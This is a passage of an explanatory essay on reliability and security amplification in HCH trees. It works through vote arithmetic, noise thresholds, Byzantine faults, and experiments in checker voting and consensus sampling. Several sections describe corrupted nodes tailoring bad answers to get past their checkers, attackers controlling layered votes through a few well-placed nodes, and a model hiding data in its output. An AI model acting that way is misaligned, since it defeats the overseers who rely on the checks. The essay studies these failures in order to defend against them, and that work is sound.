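# Reliability and Security Amplification in HCH Trees with Corrupted Nodes

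## Trees of people consulting copies of themselves, and how a node goes wrong

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI safety research. A person who receives a question may consult copies of themselves before answering. Each copy gets one sub-question and may consult further copies, without end. This forms a tree, with the original question at the root, sub-questions branching off below it and answers travelling back up. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano chose the name, which contains itself because the definition does. A node is one person, or an AI model that imitates the person, answering one question in the tree.

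In Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016), a person works out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water by asking a weak question-answering program simpler questions. Replacing the program with copies of the person gives an HCH tree one level deep. The person at the root asks one copy how to measure solubility and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. A second copy, who doesn't need to know that the original question involves sugar, reports that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt. A third reports that it dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. The root compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

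### What the tree is for

Nobody could run the full tree, because it is infinitely deep. Researchers study it because it is the ideal behind a practical training method meant for supervising AI systems. Training an AI system requires scoring its work. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the labels on photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", which one person can neither perform nor judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. The results of such work can take years to appear, so people usually score something easier that tends to accompany success. But a system trained hard on users' reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate the users.

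A person who can't defend a network may still be able to divide the job into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the job of defending a set of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Further splitting eventually produces tasks a person can do, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can find the right smaller pieces and that they can handle the smallest ones.

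Capability amplification combines many weak agents into a slower, more capable one. Christiano states the problem in terms of policies, which are rules that map inputs to outputs. Given a policy A, the task is to build a strictly better policy A⁺, using any number of calls to A and any other available tools. A⁺ may be far slower than A. In Christiano's example, A runs in one second and A⁺ has a day. If the starting policy does nothing, one round of amplification produces the person working alone. A second round gives the person helpers who work alone, and each further round adds a level to the tree. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point that Christiano describes as "very similar to HCH". How capable that fixed point would be is an open question. Christiano's test case is writing a good textbook on general relativity using copies who each last one day and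 have never learned calculus. No single copy would ever understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies.

Distillation addresses the slowness by training one fast model to reproduce what the amplified group does. The model then takes the helpers' places in the next group. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the model at first answers at random, so the human does all the work. The model then learns to copy the human's simplest answers, which lets the human answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones. The model learns those new answers too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team, although nobody ever assembles that team and the model may reach its answers by a different route. Hubinger (2020) states in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*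 that this sort of training reaches HCH itself only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran the cycle on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the cycle can be stable but, as the paper acknowledges, no evidence about whether people can split real problems this way.

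### Why every node has to be benign

A tree that answers hard questions is useful only if its answers are honest attempts to help. The argument that they will be starts with the individual node. A node is benign if it is not trying to cause harm, though it can still give wrong answers. Corrigibility is a stronger condition. A corrigible node cooperates with the person it serves and leaves that person able to correct it. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) lists what such an agent helps people do: find out whether they built the right system and fix their mistakes, stay informed and avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions, remain in effective control of their resources, and make sure that all of this continues.

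The argument for safety is inductive and starts with a benign person. A benign person with benign helpers ought to make a benign group. A model that faithfully learns from that group ought to be benign too, and it becomes the helper in the next round. Every step requires all the nodes to be benign, because the output of a corrupted node (one that has stopped being benign) goes into its parent's answer and, through distillation, into the next model's training data. Hubinger likewise says that the safety of HCH depends heavily on which people are in it and what policy they follow.

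Values vary by degree, and a helper whose values are slightly off in the first round might produce one whose values are badly off by the twentieth, so it may seem odd to treat "benign" as a yes-or-no property. Christiano answers with an argument from corrigibility: an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would like that idea to improve, so it helps improve it, and small errors shrink over time. Only large jumps remain a danger, and those can be counted as separate events. *Corrigibility* concludes that his earlier arguments about reliability and security should have been about corrigibility, but calls the revised argument "not at all formal".

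Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubts that this can be relied on. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky worries that a system might look corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is intelligent enough to reconsider the principle of corrigibility. Christiano rejects this objection because he expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a principle it might reconsider. But he concedes that if a machine has to learn corrigible reasoning, the learning can fail like any other learning, so learned corrigibility is not an adequate protection against unreliable nodes. The obvious place to look for other protection is the way the tree combines its nodes.

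### Bad luck, bad inputs and bad sums

In random failure, each copy fails independently with some small probability ε, whatever the question. For example, one copy in a thousand might answer spitefully. Since the other copies are probably fine, one natural remedy is to ask several copies the same question and take a majority vote.

An attack is an input that makes a node fail with high probability. Suppose a node in the network example has to judge a line in a log file that the intruder wrote. The line might contain a threat or an argument that persuades the node to commit sabotage. A fresh copy is the same person and will probably fall for the same line, so a vote among ten copies gives little protection. Language models can fail in a similar but milder way without an attacker. In *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, made almost no errors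 at most steps of a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. But at a few "hard steps" in the larger puzzles, where the board position was awkward, they went wrong more than half the time. Their errors were consistent, so no number of votes would correct them.

A tree can also go wrong without any corrupted nodes, if honest nodes each do something reasonable but the combined result is harmful. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a related difficulty with taking neural networks apart to inspect them: each piece has to be benign, and the pieces also have to be unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome.

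### How small failure rates add up

Random failure is the easiest of these to quantify. If each decision has a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision is enough to spoil the final answer, then a group whose ten members each make one independent decision fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of the time. The group may be much more capable than any one member, but it fails nearly ten times as often. If a model distilled from the group inherits its failure rate, and ten copies of that model form the next group, that group fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time.

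The same sum works for a whole tree. If every node above the bottom level consults b copies, and there are d levels below the root, the tree has N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ nodes, and the chance that at least one of them is bad is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ten sub-questions per node and ε = 0.1%, it grows like this:

| Levels below the root | Nodes | Chance of at least one bad node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
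| 1 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 111 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 67% |
| 4 | 11,111 | over 99.99% |

If each person in a tree of 1,111 is benign 999 times in 1,000, the tree contains at least one bad person about two times in three. To lower that chance to 1%, each person would have to fail no more than about once in 110,000 questions.

Honest errors build up in the same way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that a language model with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps, far short of the million their puzzle requires. They defend splitting a task into many separate calls, even though this creates more places for it to fail, because one long call also becomes less reliable as it goes on, and short calls allow correction at each step. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with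 each extra level of depth, because a right answer at one level needs several right answers from the level below.

The table shows how often a tree contains a bad node. That equals the chance of a bad answer only if one bad node always spoils the final answer, which is a worst-case assumption. In the 1,111-node tree, 1,000 nodes are at the bottom level, where a bad node might have supplied one cost estimate among hundreds, or an answer so strange that its parent rejects it. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately chose a task that tolerates no errors, and they mention the objection that large real-world tasks might survive a few.

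The tree's reliability depends heavily on how well parents handle bad sub-answers. Let q be the chance that a bad sub-answer spoils its parent's answer. The failure rate at any level is then at most ε plus bq times the failure rate one level down. If bq is less than 1, the failure rate is at most ε/(1 − bq) at any depth. With ten sub-questions per node and q = 5%, that ceiling is 0.2%. With q = 20%, the three-level tree fails about 1.5% of the time. This is far better than 67%, but the rate roughly doubles with each further level until it is no longer small. A parent that asks ten sub-questions must therefore neutralise more than 90% of bad sub-answers for the ceiling to apply.

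That may be within reach for honest mistakes. A corrupted node is harder to handle because it can choose the answer most likely to get past its parent, and since both are copies of the same person, it is exactly as clever as the parent. This is a decent reason to plan for the worst case, even though the average case is less severe. The formula fails under attack because the failures are no longer independent. The right input could raise the failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100% for every node that reads it.

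Assuming that a person stays benign on every possible input would make the failure rate zero and the induction sound. That is a strong assumption about any person, and even stronger about a model trained to imitate them. The open question is whether a tree can reduce its failure rate without that assumption, when its people are benign only most of the time and on most inputs.

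## Voting against independent random errors

A tree can become more reliable against random failure even if none of its people do. Reliability amplification means combining agents that each fail with probability ε into a group that fails much less often. In its simplest form, three copies of an agent answer the same question separately, and the group returns the answer that at least two of them give. Voting works directly only if the question has one right answer, because good copies then agree. If a question has many acceptable answers, good copies may give different ones, so counting votes is not enough.

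The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, each with probability ε²(1 − ε). It is also wrong if all three fail, with probability ε³. The total is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 0.1% this comes to about three in a million, more than 300 times better than a single copy. For ε = 10% it is 2.8%, less than four times better. At 50% the vote has no effect on the error rate, and above 50% it raises it. For example, copies that are wrong 62% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 68% of the time.

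The formula is pessimistic in assuming that all failed copies give the same wrong answer. If wrong answers scatter, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, prove a version of this for circuits whose signals take q values instead of two. If an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong values, and each component can have very many inputs, reliable computation is possible at any error rate below (q − 1)/q, which is 50% for yes-or-no signals and 90% for signals with ten values. But corrupted copies trying to win a vote would do best to give the same wrong answer, so the two-valued formula is safer for a tree.

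### Where the vote takes place

The tree from the previous section has 1,111 nodes, ten sub-questions per node and ε = 0.1%. If one bad node is enough to spoil the final answer, this tree fails 67% of the time. Running the whole tree three times and taking a majority of the three final answers raises the failure rate to 75%, because each run is more likely to fail than succeed. Adding more trees raises it further. At this error rate, a vote at the root helps only if the tree has fewer than about 690 nodes.

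Voting at every node is far more reliable than running three separate trees with the same total number of calls. Three copies answer each bottom-level question, and the majority answer goes to all three copies of the parent, which then vote in turn. Each vote fails about three times in a million and the tree holds 1,111 votes, so the final answer is bad about 0.33% of the time. Most separately run trees contain at least one error, which is enough to ruin the whole tree, whereas a local vote fails only if at least two copies err on the same question.

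In local voting, the three copies of a parent can share helpers only if they ask the same sub-questions, so they have to vote on the questions as well as the answers. Alternatively, each copy can choose its own sub-questions and consult its own helpers. The three copies' errors then stay independent at every level, and a vote at one level can correct an error left uncorrected at the level below. This is extremely reliable, but the number of calls grows thirtyfold with each level instead of tenfold.

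| Arrangement | Calls to nodes | Chance of a bad final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 1,111 | 67% |
| Three trees, one vote at the root | 3,333 | 75% |
| Three copies of every node, shared helpers | 3,333 | 0.33% |
| Three copies of every node, separate helpers | 83,793 | 0.0003% |

### When the vote itself can fail

These figures assume a perfect count. A program can count identical answers without error, but if a node has to judge whether two answers agree, that node can fail like any other. Suppose the counter reports the wrong result with probability η, and each of the three answers is wrong with probability p. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the counter works, or if the majority is right and the counter fails. Adding the two cases gives

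p′ = η + (1 − 2η)(3p² − 2p³).

The result can therefore never be more reliable than the counter. If a node that fails 0.1% of the time counts the votes of three nodes like itself, the result is wrong 0.1003% of the time, which is slightly worse than asking one node. In the tree with shared helpers, using one such counter at each node raises the chance of a bad final answer back to 67%.

A fallible vote can still stop errors from building up, provided that p′ is smaller than p. The difference factorises:

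p′ − p = (1 − 2p)[(1 − 2η)p² − (1 − 2η)p + η].

For p below one half the first factor is positive, so the vote helps only where the expression in square brackets is negative. That requires the quadratic to have two real roots. Its discriminant is (1 − 2η)(1 − 6η), so η has to be less than 1/6. Repeated rounds of voting then move the error rate, from any starting point below one half, towards the smaller root:

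p₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6η)/(1 − 2η))) ≈ η + 3η² for small η.

A counter that fails 1% of the time holds the error rate at about 1.03%. A counter that fails 8% of the time holds it at 10.7%, and one that fails 15% of the time holds it at 31%. If the counter's failure rate η is 1/6 or more, every round makes the answer less reliable, until it is no better than a coin toss.

With more voters, a vote can tolerate a less reliable counter. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the calculation to any odd number of voters and gives a number that is always enough to reach a chosen level of reliability. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time and the counter fails 0.1% of the time, the bound gives 15 voters for an error rate below 0.2%, though a direct calculation shows that nine are enough. No number of voters will bring the error rate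 below 0.1%, because the counter alone fails that often.

### Von Neumann's construction and the exact limits

The threshold of 1/6 goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) how a machine or a brain can work reliably when its parts misfire. He worried that the output of a long chain of unreliable parts would have nothing to do with the input. His example is a loop that stores one bit by circulating it repeatedly. If each cycle flips the bit with probability ε, then after s cycles the stored bit's advantage over a coin toss shrinks to (1 − 2ε)ˢ of its original value. With ε = 0.1%, about 14% of the advantage remains after a thousand cycles.

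Such a machine has to compute as well as vote. If a component fails with probability ε and combines three different signals, each wrong with probability p, its error rate can be as high as ε + 3p, because an error in any one signal can make the output wrong. Von Neumann's design uses three copies of everything and alternates the two jobs, voting on each signal and then computing the next step from the results. The error rate stays under control if some p satisfies ε + 3p′ ≤ p, where p′ is the error rate after a vote by components that also fail with probability ε. Such a p exists only if ε is below 0.73%, a far stricter limit than the 1/6 for voting alone. For a final error rate of 2%, the components may fail no more than 0.41% of the time.

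Each extra level of the construction also requires three copies of everything before it, so a machine 20 levels deep needs about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, components. Von Neumann called this impractical and turned to a second method, multiplexing, which carries each signal on a large bundle of lines. The bundle counts as "on" if nearly all its lines are on. No single component decides the result, so the last counter's error rate no longer limits how reliable the result can be. According to *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989), the reliable version of a circuit with N components needs a number of components proportional to N log N.

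An HCH node with ten sub-questions resembles a component with ten inputs, so the limit for a tree is even lower. Repeating von Neumann's calculation with ten inputs instead of three gives a limit of about 0.08%, if nodes and counters fail equally often. The example tree, at 0.1%, is just over the limit, but this hardly matters with only three levels. If each copy of a parent has its own helpers and counters, the final answer is bad about 0.19% of the time, and more than half of that comes from errors in the last count. The rate rises with depth, passing 1% at ten levels and reaching about 40% at twelve. A ten-level tree has eleven billion nodes before triplication, so the limit applies more to the idealised infinite tree than to anything people are likely to build.

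Von Neumann noted that 0.73% reflected his particular design. Hajek and Weller found the exact limit for formulas 35 years later, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (1991). Formulas are circuits in which each component's output goes to only one other component, as in a tree. They proved that if three-input components fail with probability 1/6 or more, formulas built from them cannot reliably compute every function, whether or not they use majority votes. Below 1/6, every function has a formula that computes it reliably. "Reliably" here means only that the overall error rate stays below some fixed number less than one half.

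The positive half of the result requires every component to fail with the same, exactly known probability. If a component may fail less often than its stated rate, the limit lies between 8.4% and 1/6, but Hajek and Weller did not determine where. Nobody knows a person's failure rate on a given question that precisely, so 8.4% is the more relevant figure for people and models.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for components with any odd number k of inputs:

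½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 1/6 for three inputs, 23% for five and 32% for eleven, and approaches 50% as k grows. With two inputs a majority vote is impossible, but Evans and another computer scientist, Nicholas Pippenger, had already shown that reliable formulas still exist below an error rate of about 8.9%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that this limit is exact: at or above it, no formula built from two-input components can reliably compute every function.

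A person in the example tree, who fails one time in a thousand, is far below all of the thresholds for individual components and would need only a modest improvement to meet the strict limit for ten sub-questions. If random failure were the only danger, it would be an engineering problem with a known solution, though one that requires a lot of extra work.

### Faults that someone chooses

All of this depends on failures occurring at random. Recursive majority shows the difference this makes most clearly. Voters form groups of three, the majority answers from three groups are put to another vote, and so on until one result remains.

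When errors are random, layering makes a vote slightly less reliable. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) proves that a direct vote is right more often than a layered vote among the same number of independent voters, as long as each voter is right more than half the time. Nine voters who each err 10% of the time reach the wrong result 0.09% of the time in a direct vote and 0.23% of the time in three groups of three.

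If an attacker can choose which voters fail, layering can make a majority vote much easier to control. To control a group of three, the attacker needs only two of its members, and to control each of those two, only two of the three below it. With ten levels of voting there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 voters at the bottom, and the attacker needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, or 1.7%. A direct vote would require 29,525. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, show more generally that in a recursive majority of n voters, a group of about n^0.63 can be enough to decide the result, a share that approaches zero as n grows.

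The same structure would almost never fail from independent random errors. If 1.7% of the bottom voters failed at random, the chance of a wrong result would be less than 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰. Even at 40%, it would be around 1 in 10³⁵. So testing with random errors, however many, doesn't show how a layered vote would hold up against an opponent. *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying* (Galam, 2017) describes the same weakness in layered elections, where a tiny lobby can win by occupying the right few places at the bottom. Galam adds that there is currently no feasible way to detect such an arrangement.

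The tree with three copies of every node is even more vulnerable. An attacker needs to corrupt only two of its 3,333 copies, if both belong to the same node and a bad answer there spoils the final answer. The attacker may not have to target specific copies, since all copies of a node read the same text and may fail together.

Computer scientists' standard model for the worst kind of fault is the Byzantine fault, in which a participant may lie and may tell different lies to different people. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that n participants can reach agreement despite f such faults only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one faulty participant requires at least four participants in total, and tolerating ten requires at least 31.

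Three participants are too few because the honest ones can't work out who is lying. Suppose A tells B "yes" and tells C "no". When B asks C what A said, C truthfully reports "no". B can't tell whether A gave two different answers or C is misreporting A, because B receives the same messages in both cases. A fourth participant gives B another report, so B can go with the majority.

The theorem assumes that participants can't sign their messages in a way others can verify. With signatures, C could prove what A had said, and agreement would be possible with any number of traitors. The protocols that achieve the bound also assume that messages arrive within a known time, that recipients know who sent them, and that at most f participants are faulty. If a trusted program collects everyone's answers and announces the majority, 2f + 1 participants are enough. HCH usually has something close to this,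 because a parent or a program collects the helpers' answers. The stricter bound applies if copies have to agree on an answer among themselves.

Byzantine agreement also guarantees less than a tree needs. It ensures that all honest nodes end up with the same answer, and that they keep their original answer if they agreed at the start. If they start out divided, they may agree on a wrong answer. If one input corrupts every copy that reads it, f equals n and the theorem gives no guarantee.

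### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting at every step of a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate job for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next call.

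For each move, a program collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. In general, if one call is right with probability a and all errors take the same form, a required lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

aᵏ / (aᵏ + (1 − a)ᵏ).

If a is 99.9%, a lead of two votes leaves roughly a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, so a run of a million steps succeeds about 35% of the time. A lead of three cuts the chance of error to one in a billion, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Since each extra vote divides the error rate by about a thousand, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s. The total number of calls therefore grows as s log s, as does the number of components needed with von Neumann's bundles.

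The small step size was essential because two answers count as a match only if they are identical, and long sequences of moves rarely are. A call that had to make 1,000 moves at 99.9% accuracy per move would get them all right about 37% of the time. In the model of Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The program also threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Long answers were a sign of confusion, and the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten beyond about 700 tokens. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there should have been at most one or two such moves in the whole run,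 but without strict discarding there were many more.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Three votes settled the vast majority of moves, but move 10,241 took 18. In the failed attempts that the paper prints for that move, the model read one peg's stack from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. The wrong answers gave the same move but different resulting positions, which split their vote, and the right answer eventually won. One unusually hard step can therefore use up a margin that is ample everywhere else.

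This is good evidence that node-level voting works at a large scale, under conditions that suit it unusually well. The experimenters supplied the strategy and fixed the step size in advance. The strategy allowed exactly one right move at each position, so a program could count votes by comparing answers character by character, with an error rate of effectively zero. The model never had to decide how to divide the problem, which an HCH node has to do constantly. Meyerson and colleagues state that they tested the execution of a plan and left finding one to later work.

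They did take a first step in that direction with long multiplication. They used some model calls to propose ways to split a problem in two, others to vote on the proposals, and further votes to settle how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. The decomposition now came from the model, but the final answers were still either right or wrong.

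### Voting on whether to accept an answer

If a single copy is wrong more than half the time, a majority of copies is usually wrong even more often, as in the tree with one vote at the root. Having different people produce and judge answers can avoid this. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their version repeated checking with regeneration. One model writes an answer, and n checkers independently vote to approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the first model writes a new answer.

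The method works if checkers approve good answers more often than bad ones. Let b be the share of bad answers that the first model produces, and let P_good and P_bad be the chances that a good or a bad answer collects at least k approvals. The share of bad answers among those that get through is then

b·P_bad / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good).

Watts and Sokol tested voting with six checkers on two tasks. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final answer 62% of the time. Checkers approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones, and the failure rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the second, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

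The paper says both tests required four approvals out of six, but this rule doesn't match the paper's own formula. With the published approval rates, requiring four approvals should reduce the first task's failure rate to about 4%. Requiring three gives 15.5%, exactly the prediction reported in the paper, and the second task shows the same mismatch. The system probably accepted answers with three approvals. If so, the results understate how much the four-approval rule can reduce failures.

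The main advantage over the million-step experiment is that no two answers have to match. The checkers only have to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than producing one. A program counts their approvals, and a higher threshold can make up for their mistakes, so one fallible checker doesn't limit how low the error rate can go. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with cost if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. Using their more cautious estimates, they calculate that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at 109 times the basic cost on the first task and 160 times on the second.

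Those last figures deserve little weight because they extrapolate from only 50 sampled answers per task. A sample that small would almost certainly miss a rare bad answer that checkers tend to approve, and at very low failure rates, such answers are the only ones that matter. The authors acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. It may often hold anyway for honest mistakes, but a corrupted node would look for the bad answer that the checkers are most likely to approve. If the input itself has corrupted the node, every regeneration gives it another attempt.

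## Reliability amplification when there is no single right answer

A tree would be most useful for open questions, such as how to defend a network or explain general relativity, and these seldom have a single right answer. In October 2016, Christiano posed the reliability amplification problem in a form that covers them.

### A small chance of drawing a bad policy

Christiano treats an unreliable agent as a distribution A over policies, so that using the agent means drawing one policy at random. He calls A "ε-close" to benign if some distribution B, made up only of benign policies, lies within total variation distance ε of it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of policies:

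d(A, B) = max over all sets S of |A(S) − B(S)|.

If one policy in a thousand in A is spiteful and the rest are benign, A is within 0.001 of a benign distribution B, because spiteful policies have total probability 0.001 under A and zero under B. In effect, a draw from A is benign with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε, where ε is 0.001 in this example.

The task is to use A to build a new distribution A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is much smaller than ε. The same rules apply as in capability amplification. The capability requirement rules out trivial solutions such as an agent that refuses every question, which would be perfectly benign.

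One reader objected that bad behaviour should depend on the question. If some questions make an agent fail nearly every time, voting makes failure on them more likely. Christiano's definition excludes such cases because a benign policy must be benign on every input, so ε is the chance of drawing a bad policy, not the share of inputs that are dangerous. He treats inputs that corrupt most copies as a separate problem, security amplification.

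The same reader asked why an agent that is benign on every input would ever fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine many copies of him into a group that wants this on only one day in a billion. He considers this "probably possible", because a large group of mostly corrigible agents rarely has more than one incorrigible member. If each copy is incorrigible on one day in a million, a group of 45 would have two or more incorrigible members less than once in a billion days. The difficulty is getting the group to behave well when it has exactly one incorrigible member.

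For a trained model, the random event may be the training run. If one run in a thousand produces a malicious model, three copies of that model are all malicious because they come from the same run. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates reliability amplification with three instances of one language model that each analyse the same patient's symptoms. A vote among the three can correct errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not a fault that all three acquired in training. Protecting against such a fault would require separately trained models.

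### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano's proposed scheme starts by drawing three agents from A. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes. The group carries out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie. With ε = 0.1%, the possible groups are:

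| Bad agents among the three | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | A good action |
| One | 0.299% | Depends on whether the good agents recognise each other |
| Two or three | 0.0003% | Probably a bad action |

The last row is the chance that a majority fails, which is small enough to ignore. The scheme therefore depends on groups with exactly one bad agent. If these groups chose a proposal at random, they would choose the bad one a third of the time, and a third of 0.299% is almost exactly the original 0.1%. In general, if the bad agent's proposal wins with probability r when the other two agents are good, the group fails with probability of about

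3rε + 3ε².

The vote therefore improves reliability only if r is below about one third. At r = 5%, the failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.015%.

Christiano hopes that good agents can recognise each other, or each other's good proposals, better than chance. In his view any real advantage would reduce the failure rate, and repeating the procedure with groups of groups could reduce it a great deal. A simple model shows how much recognition the vote requires. Suppose that every agent approves its own proposal, and that a good agent also approves the other good proposal with probability g and the bad one with probability f. The bad agent approves only its own. If these choices are independent, then

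r = (1 − f)²(1 − g)²/3 + 2f(1 − f)(1 − g + g²/3) + f².

The three terms cover the cases in which the bad proposal wins approval from neither, one or both of the good agents.

The approval rates that Watts and Sokol measured give some idea of realistic values for g and f. With the rates from their mathematics task (g = 73% and f = 21%), the bad proposal would win about one time in five, and one round of voting would cut the failure rate by about 40%. With the rates from their password task (g = 95% and f = 18%), one round would cut the failure rate by nearly 60%. Both cuts are far smaller than a perfect majority vote achieves, and a bad agent could shrink them further by designing its proposal to win approval.

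In this model, approval voting can make a group less reliable than a single agent if the agents are only slightly better than chance at telling good proposals from bad ones. With g = 60% and f = 50%, for example, the bad proposal wins 52% of the time. The bad agent has an advantage because the good agents sometimes approve its proposal, but it never approves theirs.

A different rule would make it enough. Suppose the group picks one of its members at random as a judge, who chooses between the other two proposals. If the judge is the bad agent, both proposals are good. If the judge is good and picks the good proposal with probability p, the bad one wins with probability 1 − p. Overall,

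r = 2(1 − p)/3,

which is below one third whenever p is above one half. With p = 60%, each round cuts a small failure rate by 20%. A tenfold reduction would then take 11 rounds and 3¹¹ = 177,147 agents, so weak recognition is usable but expensive.

### Good answers that can't recognise one another

Reliability amplification requires some ability to recognise good answers. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent picks among the hundred at random. If copies of the agent with good answers can't recognise other good answers, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest. Any procedure that treats the hundred answers alike will return the bad one 1% of the time, however many copies take part.

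Voting can even raise the failure rate. Suppose 5% of copies are corrupted and all give the same bad answer, while the other 95% split evenly among the 99 good answers. Each good answer gets a little under 1% of the votes, so in a large vote the bad answer almost always wins. If there were only one right answer, the good copies would all vote for it, and any scatter among the errors would increase its lead.

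Copies can sometimes agree without giving the same answer. The method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) relies on a language model's ability to calculate its probability of producing any given text. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. A randomly chosen model produces a candidate answer, and all k models calculate their probability of producing it. The method accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the candidate, it tries again, up to T times, and then abstains.

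This method can remove a bad model in the hundred-answer example. Suppose two good models choose evenly among the 99 good answers and a third model always gives the bad one. Both good models give the bad answer probability zero, so the average of its two lowest probabilities is zero and the method never accepts it. For each good answer, the three probabilities are 1/99, 1/99 and 0. The average of the two lowest is 1/198 and the average of all three is 2/297, so the method accepts with probability equal to their ratio, 3/4. Each try produces an answer half the time, so the chance that ten tries all fail is less than one in a thousand.

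The 1% floor returns if all the models share the risk. Three models that each choose evenly among all hundred answers give the bad one the same probability, so the method returns it 1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that their method's risk is at most T times the average risk of the s safest models, for any definition of "unsafe". This protects against a minority of bad models but doesn't make the good ones safer.

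The method also needs the good models to overlap, meaning that they assign reasonable probability to some of the same answers. If each good model always gives a single answer, and no two give the same one, the method always abstains. With three models, two of them safe and sharing 20% of their probability, it abstains with probability at most 0.9ᵀ. However, the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text.

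Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images with 30 prompts. They used a publicly available model, Janus-Pro-7B, as two ordinary sources and as a third source that hid a made-up credit card number in the picture. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one try and on none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, and so overlapped completely, and because the third source was easy to detect, since it assigned probability one to its own picture.

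*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it never abstains. The modified method records acceptance probabilities after failed tries and identifies models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task. Kalai and colleagues show that a sampler that always answers and uses only the models' probabilities can't guarantee a risk lower than 1/Z times that of the safest models, where Z is the chance that a single try succeeds. This factor is very large when good models rarely overlap.

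People in an HCH tree cannot calculate how likely they were to write a particular paragraph. They have to judge whether someone else's answer is good instead, so Christiano's scheme begins with a conversation.

### Plans that outlast a single vote

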